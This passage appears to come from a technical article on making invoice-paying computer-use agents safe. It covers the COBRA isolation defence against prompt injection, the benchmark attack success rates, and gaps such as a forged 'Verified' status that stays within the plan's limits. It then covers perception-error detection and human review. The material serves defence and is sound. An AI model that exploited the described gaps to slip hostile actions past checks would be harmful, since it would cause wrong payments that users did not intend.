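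The second row would also stop an accidental click on the wrong invoice. The third row is the remaining weakness, because the plan permits this request and the request contains neither the invoice's status nor the position of the auto-pay switch. Zingrillo and colleagues describe the same problem with a shopping site whose checkout request lists the items but not the displayed price. COBRA could handle the invoice better if the plan took the status from a source it can verify, such as an approved tool that returns the invoice's record.

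On STEER-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent, 89.5% of the time against plain isolation, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of plain isolation's performance on harmless tasks, with four false alarms in 138 runs.

The benchmark has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. The 0% attack success rate against COBRA covers all 199 cases, but the other agents could run only 74 of them because the rest need features such as MCP tools. To check that COBRA's protections were stopping the attacks, the researchers disabled the relevant protection for each group of attacks, and the success rate rose to between 55% and 100%.

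However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. It therefore tests whether COBRA enforces its limits, and wouldn't count an attack that stays within them, such as the forged "Verified". The attacker in this study also can't adapt to the plan, whereas the earlier work on isolation assumed that an attacker could roughly predict it.

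WASP, a set of attacks on web agents developed by other researchers, includes 19 that COBRA could in principle detect from the requests they cause. Without approved site descriptions, COBRA blocked the five that led to another website but none of the 14 that misused the same website. With descriptions, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post, which COBRA can't judge.

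COBRA's network checks also don't cover actions that use neither HTTP nor MCP, such as a desktop program changing a local file or an email program sending a message over another protocol. The fixed plan still prevents hostile text from adding such an action, but the checks can't detect a wrong value in one that the plan already contains.

Isolation still makes strong models less useful. Zingrillo and colleagues ran 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of them as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it served as both planner and vision model in COBRA. The small UI-TARS model completed 23.5% alone and 36.8% in COBRA with GPT-5 as its planner, but at least part of that gain comes from GPT-5's planning.

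A planner can recover some of the loss by writing five candidate plans and merging them into one program before the run. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 of the 361. For payments, success on the first attempt matters more than success after several tries. The average cost per task rose from $0.33, including retries, to $0.59.

The strongest protection depends on site descriptions that few websites publish. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. A person still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes. A company that runs its own accounts software can write and maintain the description itself. It can also make the approval request include the invoice's status and auto-pay setting, and have its server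 reject any value that doesn't match the record.

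## Catching perception errors before and after an action

A planner can't tell from the report "auto-pay: off" or the point (1224, 806) how likely either is to be wrong, because a perception model's reports are just as fluent and its coordinates just as exact when it is guessing. The agent therefore needs a separate measure of confidence.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated perception sub-agent gives 90% confidence for each of 1,000 switch readings, about 900 should be correct. Abstention means declining to answer or act when confidence is too low, for example by passing an invoice to a person.

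Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested confidence scores for clicks by four open models and by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, they asked Gemini to state its confidence in its clicks on ScreenSpot-V2. The answers fell into two groups (confidence here is 1 minus the paper's risk score):

| Average stated confidence | Clicks | Correct |
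|---|---|---|
| 94% | 125 | 95.2% |
| 0% | 148 | 2.0% |

An agent that acted only on the first group would have made 125 of the 273 clicks and missed about six of them. This is excellent calibration, but Gemini got only 44.7% of the clicks right on an easy test where the four open models got 88–96%. Many of its misses may have occurred because it was poorly suited to the test's single-attempt format, and a model may recognise such failures more easily than it recognises a misread row.

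On ScreenSpot-V2, Gemini's stated confidence was much more useful for detecting wrong clicks than that of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kumar and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong click gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gemini scored 0.966, GPT-5.4 scored 0.556 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.524. On UI-Vision, Gemini's score fell to 0.636.

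AUROC measures how well a model's confidence scores separate correct clicks from wrong ones, not whether the scores are calibrated. A model that always states 45% confidence and is right 45% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate correct clicks from wrong ones. If a model instead states 99% for every correct click and 98% for every wrong one, its scores separate them perfectly but are misleading as probabilities. A developer can correct the second model's scores by checking on labelled examples how often each stated value is right, but this can't fix the first model because it gives every click the same score.

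### SafeGround: measuring the spread of repeated clicks

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, calculate uncertainty from a grounding model's clicks alone, so their method also works with models whose internals are hidden. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The software sends the same screenshot and instruction to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It picks one of the ten points at random as the proposed click.
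2. **Group.** It divides the screen into squares of 14×14 pixels and counts the points in each. It drops squares with no more than 30% of the highest count and joins neighbouring squares into regions.
3. **Measure the spread.** It combines three measures of how widely the points scatter into one uncertainty score.
4. **Set a threshold.** It uses held-out requests with known targets to find the highest uncertainty at which the error rate is still acceptable.
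5. **Act or pass the case on.** If the score is at or below the threshold, the agent clicks. Otherwise it abstains or asks a stronger model.

For the third step, let S₁ and S₂ be the average share of points per square in the two densest regions. With M regions, let pᵢ be region i's average share divided by the sum of those averages. Then

ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) ÷ S₁

dispersion = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log M

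lack of concentration = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

uncertainty = 0.2 × ambiguity + 0.2 × dispersion + 0.6 × lack of concentration

Suppose seven of the ten points fall in one square on the "Approve" button for invoice 4471, and the other three fall in one square on the button below. The three measures are 0.43, 0.88 and 0.42, which gives an uncertainty of 0.51. If all ten points fall in one square, the method sets ambiguity to 0.1 and the other two measures are zero, so the uncertainty is 0.02.

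The score would also be 0.02 if the model clicked the button for invoice 4417 ten times. Repeated sampling can detect when the model's clicks vary between targets, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. It can also raise false alarms. A button 96 pixels wide spans about seven squares, so correct clicks near its two ends may count as separate regions.

### What the guarantee covers

For each possible threshold, the software counts the held-out clicks it would accept, n, and how many of those are wrong, X. The observed error rate X ÷ n could be low by luck, so the software calculates an upper limit. This is the highest true error rate R at which X or fewer errors would still have at least a 5% chance:

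upper limit = largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ X) ≥ 0.05

With 20 errors in 100 accepted clicks, the upper limit is about 28%. The software picks the highest threshold whose upper limit doesn't exceed the error rate the user will tolerate, α. The resulting guarantee is

P(error rate among accepted clicks ≤ α) ≥ 95%

The 95% confidence level accounts for chance in which requests were held out. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means new requests come from the same mix of screens and instructions as the held-out ones. It applies to the error rate averaged over all accepted clicks, so the rate on one kind of screen can be far higher. It doesn't cover planner mistakes, such as requesting the wrong invoice.

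The mathematics also has a gap, because the proof treats the threshold as fixed in advance, while the software tries every threshold on the same data and keeps the highest one that passes. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the real confidence may be somewhat below 95%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average error rate stayed below the target.

Strict targets need a lot of data. If none of n accepted held-out clicks is wrong, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). An accounts team would need 299 accepted clicks without an error to support a limit of 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%.

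### SafeGround's results

Wang and colleagues tested six grounding models on ScreenSpot-Pro and passed uncertain cases to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 53.3% by itself. The last two columns use the lowest tolerated error rate in the paper's accuracy results for each model:

| Grounding model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Tolerated error rate | Accuracy with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 0.753 | 34% | 58.7% |
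| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 0.779 | 34% | 55.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 0.816 | 34% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.802 | 34% | 53.7% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5% | 0.806 | 34% | 53.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 0.634 | 46% | 53.1% |

SafeGround ranked errors better than the average probability the model gave to its own output, by 0.02 to 0.05 in AUROC on the four models that allowed the comparison. Combining a small model with Gemini always beat the small model alone. Compared with Gemini alone, the combination was 5.4 percentage points more accurate with Holo1.5-7B, about as accurate with Holo1.5-3B, and slightly less accurate with GTA1-7B. SafeGround can therefore reduce calls to an expensive model more reliably than it can improve accuracy.

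A tolerated error rate of 34% allows about one in three accepted clicks to miss, which is too many for payments. The rate is high largely because of the models used. GPT-6 Astra misses only 7.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets without abstaining, so SafeGround could start from a much lower error rate with that model. If no threshold meets the chosen error rate, SafeGround tells the developer before deployment.

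### Rival scores and unfamiliar screens

Wang and colleagues split one benchmark at random into held-out and test requests, so the two parts had the same mix of screens. If the mix changes, the guarantee can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose accepted clicks are wrong 2% of the time on simple forms and 30% of the time in dense tables. If 90% of accepted clicks are on forms, the overall error rate is 4.8%. If only half are, the rate rises to 16% with the same threshold.

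Kumar and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in a related method, which draws a circle around the click, sized to contain the target's centre a set share of the time. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles meant to contain the centre 95%, 90% and 80% of the time did so 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% of the time, respectively. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the calibration and test data.

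The circles were also very large. For 90% coverage with the open models, the fixed radius was 833–1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro and 132–269 pixels on the easier ScreenSpot-V2. If invoice rows are 40 pixels apart, even a circle with a 132-pixel radius spans more than six rows, so a valid guarantee can still be too imprecise to protect a payment.

Kumar and colleagues compared 27 ways of scoring uncertainty. The most reliable ones analyse an open model's internal activations, often with a small classifier trained on labelled clicks. Methods of this kind ranked first in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and their best AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A team can use these methods if it runs its own perception sub-agent, but usually not if it calls a commercial model through an API.

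The study could apply only eight methods to the three commercial models. Agreement between the main click and five further samples came first in six of the 12 combinations, and stated confidence came first in the other six. The study left SafeGround's score out of this main comparison because five samples are too few to measure spread reliably.

The best method for one model was often a poor choice for another. Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods for each combination of model and dataset and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship. The average correlation was 0.79 when only the dataset changed, 0.69 when only the open model changed, and 0.08 between an open model and the commercial ones. A team that replaces its perception sub-agent should therefore choose and calibrate the confidence score again. A redesign of the accounts software or a new screenshot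 size is also a good reason to recalibrate.

Zhou and colleagues use a simpler score before each action in UIAnchor, their phone agent:

score = 0.6 × text similarity + 0.4 × readiness of the screen

Text similarity compares the planner's description of the target with the labels found on the screen. Readiness includes whether the right app is open and no dialog is in the way. The agent acts if the score is 0.7 or above and plans again if it is 0.3 or below. For scores in between, it acts and logs the step for possible review. These scores aren't probabilities. If every invoice in a table has a button labelled "Approve", the buttons all get the same text similarity, so the check probably wouldn't catch a click on the wrong row, though it could catch a dialog covering the table.

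### What a second reader adds

Suppose two models each misread the auto-pay switch 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

where e is each reader's error rate. Because a switch has only two positions, two wrong readers always agree:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Readers disagree | Wrong when they agree |
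|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Frequent agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If each model errs on 5% of labelled screens but the two almost never disagree, they are making mostly the same mistakes.

Running the same model again often does little to catch its errors. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.505 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.507 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ScreenSpot-V2, both close to chance. The AUROC reached 0.81 for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro, so repetition helps with some models.

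Changing the image between readings can detect errors better than repeated sampling. The researchers raised the screenshot's colour saturation, added noise or compressed it, then checked whether the click moved. On ScreenSpot-V2, this gave an AUROC of 0.875 for Gemini, compared with 0.557 for repeated samples. The method failed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an AUROC of 0.483.

A different model may have different blind spots. SafeGround provides indirect evidence of this. Holo1.5-7B and Gemini together scored 5.4 percentage points more than Gemini alone, so Holo must have been right where Gemini would have been wrong on at least 5.4% of all requests. The score doesn't measure how often both were wrong. A team can measure that by running both models on labelled screenshots of its own software, including cropped switches and similar invoice numbers. Deliberate attacks are harder to catch than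 accidental errors because an attacker can design an image to fool both models.

### What pixels don't show

An agent can check its reading of a screenshot against structured data that doesn't depend on vision, such as the accessibility tree. A screenshot can show the word "Approve" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button, which control has keyboard focus, or whether the software offers a direct way to press the button. The tree often contains all of this.

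*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) introduces an open-source tool layer that gives this information to existing agents, mainly on Macs. The layer lists possible targets with their text, state, position and available actions, and labels the source of each piece of evidence. It prefers accessibility data, then text recognised in the screenshot, and relies on visual judgement when neither is good enough. If a button supports the operating system's press action, the agent can use that instead of coordinates.

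Liu and colleagues tested Codex with and without the tool on tasks based on macOSWorld, a Mac desktop benchmark. Each run had up to 100 steps.

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with TACTILE |
|---|---|---|
| All scored tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Missing or unreliable accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The gain was larger where accessibility data were useful, which supports the design, but the results have no error margins. They also combine the effects of better reading, clicking and checking, so they don't measure how many misread states the tool corrected.

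A second comparison tested four agents on 96 tasks. With TACTILE, the number of completed tasks rose from 37 to 48 for Codex, from 32 to 42 for Claude Code, and, for the open-source agents, from 32 to 39 for OpenCode and from 40 to 42 for Goose. But the higher figures take the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the agent without TACTILE. The score therefore could not fall, and some of the gain may come from having three attempts.

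Structured data are missing or sparse where an application draws its own controls, such as on a design canvas, a video timeline or a remote desktop. Liu and colleagues also report controls without names, outdated entries and listed actions that don't reliably change anything. The amount of data is also a problem. In a recorded Zoom task, the tree grew to 468 elements after a date picker opened, and a tool that shortens such a list can remove the element the agent needs. Zhou and colleagues avoided the tree in their phone agent, which reduced the input from 4,600 to 1,400 tokens per step.

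For invoice 4471, the software should compare the switch's state in the tree with the perception sub-agent's reading. If the tree contains "on" and the sub-agent reports "off", the software shouldn't automatically trust either, because the model may have misread the image or the page may not have updated the tree. The record in the accounts database is better evidence than either, because it doesn't depend on the page being up to date.

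### Checking what the action did

A useful way to check an action is to predict its effects beforehand. Before approving invoice 4471, the planner can write down that its status should change from "Verified" to "Approved", that the total approved should rise by $1,250.00, and that no other invoice should change. After the action, the perception sub-agent reads the screen again without seeing the prediction, and ordinary code compares the new reading with the prediction. Checking that no other invoice changed catches a mistaken approval of invoice 4417.

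Zhou and colleagues' agent sorts each outcome into four groups:

| Outcome | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| The action worked and finished the current subtask | Moves to the next subtask |
| The action worked but the subtask isn't finished | Continues with it |
| The action led to the wrong page or app | Goes back, returns to the right app or chooses another action |
| Nothing on the screen changed | Diagnoses the problem and avoids repeating the failed action |

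The last group is risky because screenshots before and after a successful action can be identical. In one of their examples, the agent adds a song to a playlist, and a short confirmation appears and disappears between two captures. To catch such messages, Zhou and colleagues record them directly from Android. An agent without that access should check the application's record before trying again. Otherwise, it may approve or pay an invoice twice.

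Adding the module that runs the checks before and after each action raised success on AndroidWorld from 62.9% to 67.2% (73 to 78 of the 116 tasks). On editing tasks in unfamiliar apps, removing it lowered success from 57.1% to 28.6%. Those percentages match four and two tasks out of seven, so the drop is uncertain with so few tasks. Zhou and colleagues removed the module as a whole, so the results don't show how much each kind of check contributed.

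The model that judges an action's outcome also makes mistakes. A single accuracy figure, such as the 82.7% for Zhou and colleagues' reflection model, combines two kinds of error. The model can reject a successful action, which usually wastes time, or accept a failed one, which leaves the failure undetected.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successful tasks and 20% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the judge accepts 72.5% of all tasks, and about 8% of those have failed. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, 46% of the accepted tasks have failed, so the judge's acceptances are much less reliable on difficult work. A developer should measure false acceptance separately by creating known failures in a test copy of the accounts software, such as approving the wrong invoice, and counting how many the judge accepts.

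The application's own record is the strongest evidence of what a click did. After the click, the agent can confirm that the approval log lists invoice 4471 once, for the right amount. The log can't show that the approval was justified, so the agent should also check the auto-pay setting against the record before it clicks.

### Finding the component that failed

When an invoice agent pays by mistake, its final message rarely shows which part went wrong. Liu and colleagues' tool records what it observed, which target the agent chose, how it acted and what the later check found, so a developer can see whether the right button was missing from the data, removed by a filter, ranked too low, or chosen correctly but pressed the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues store the time, the action and its details, screenshots from before and after, messages from the device and the current subtask.

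A split agent also needs the handoff and the exact input the planner received, because software may shorten the report or add old memory to it. All of these records should share one identifier, along with the model versions, prompts and image sizes. A developer can then work forward from the screenshot:

| First point where the record goes wrong | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The image sent to the model doesn't show the switch clearly | Capture, cropping or resizing |
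| The image shows "on" but the handoff contains "off" | Perception sub-agent |
| The handoff contains "on" but the planner's input doesn't | Software between the models |
| The planner's input contains "on" but it orders an approval | Planner |
| The planner requests invoice 4471 but the click lands on 4417 | Grounding, coordinate conversion or a moving page |

The first error isn't always the only cause, and a developer can test this with a replay. The developer changes "off" to "on" in the saved handoff, changes nothing else and runs the planner again without letting it act. One replay isn't enough because models can give different answers to the same input. If the planner approves in all 20 runs with the original handoff and in none with the corrected one, the misreading caused the payment. If it still approves in eight of the 20 corrected runs, the planner also needs fixing.

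These records contain invoices, account details and perhaps whatever else was on the screen, so the team has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Matching the checks to the consequences

Checking every reading twice would cancel much of the speed that the perception sub-agent was meant to provide. Liu and colleagues divide risky actions such as sending something outside the organisation into four phases: locate, draft, verify and submit. An invoice agent can use the same idea and concentrate its checks just before the step it can't undo:

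| Step | Cost of an error | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll the list and open invoice 4471 | A wasted step | One reading |
| Add a filter or prepare a draft | A change the agent can undo | A second look afterwards |
| Approve the invoice | A wrong or duplicate payment | Two different sources for every condition, a fresh comparison just before the click and the approval log afterwards |
| Any approval where the sources disagree or a field isn't visible | A wrong or duplicate payment | A person decides |

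A simple rule is to ask a person when

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of asking

If two independent readers agree that auto-pay is off, the 0.28% error rate in the earlier example gives an expected loss of about $3.50 on a duplicate $1,250 payment that the company can't recover, so a $2 review would be worthwhile. With a correlation of 0.5 between the readers' errors, the expected loss is about ten times as high. If the company can usually recover a duplicate payment for $50 of staff time, the expected loss with independent readers falls to 14 cents, which is less than the cost of the review.

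A person also has to check each invoice on which the readers disagree. Two independent readers that each misread the switch 5% of the time would disagree on 95 of every 1,000 invoices because of the switch alone. Reading the status and auto-pay setting from the accounts database would remove most of those cases, so a company with access to the database should base the decision on it and keep screen reading as a cross-check.

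The reviewer needs to see the full-size crop of the invoice's row, with each reading and its source beside it. A reviewer who gets only the agent's summary, "Invoice 4471 is verified and ready to approve", is no more likely to notice the switch than the planner was.
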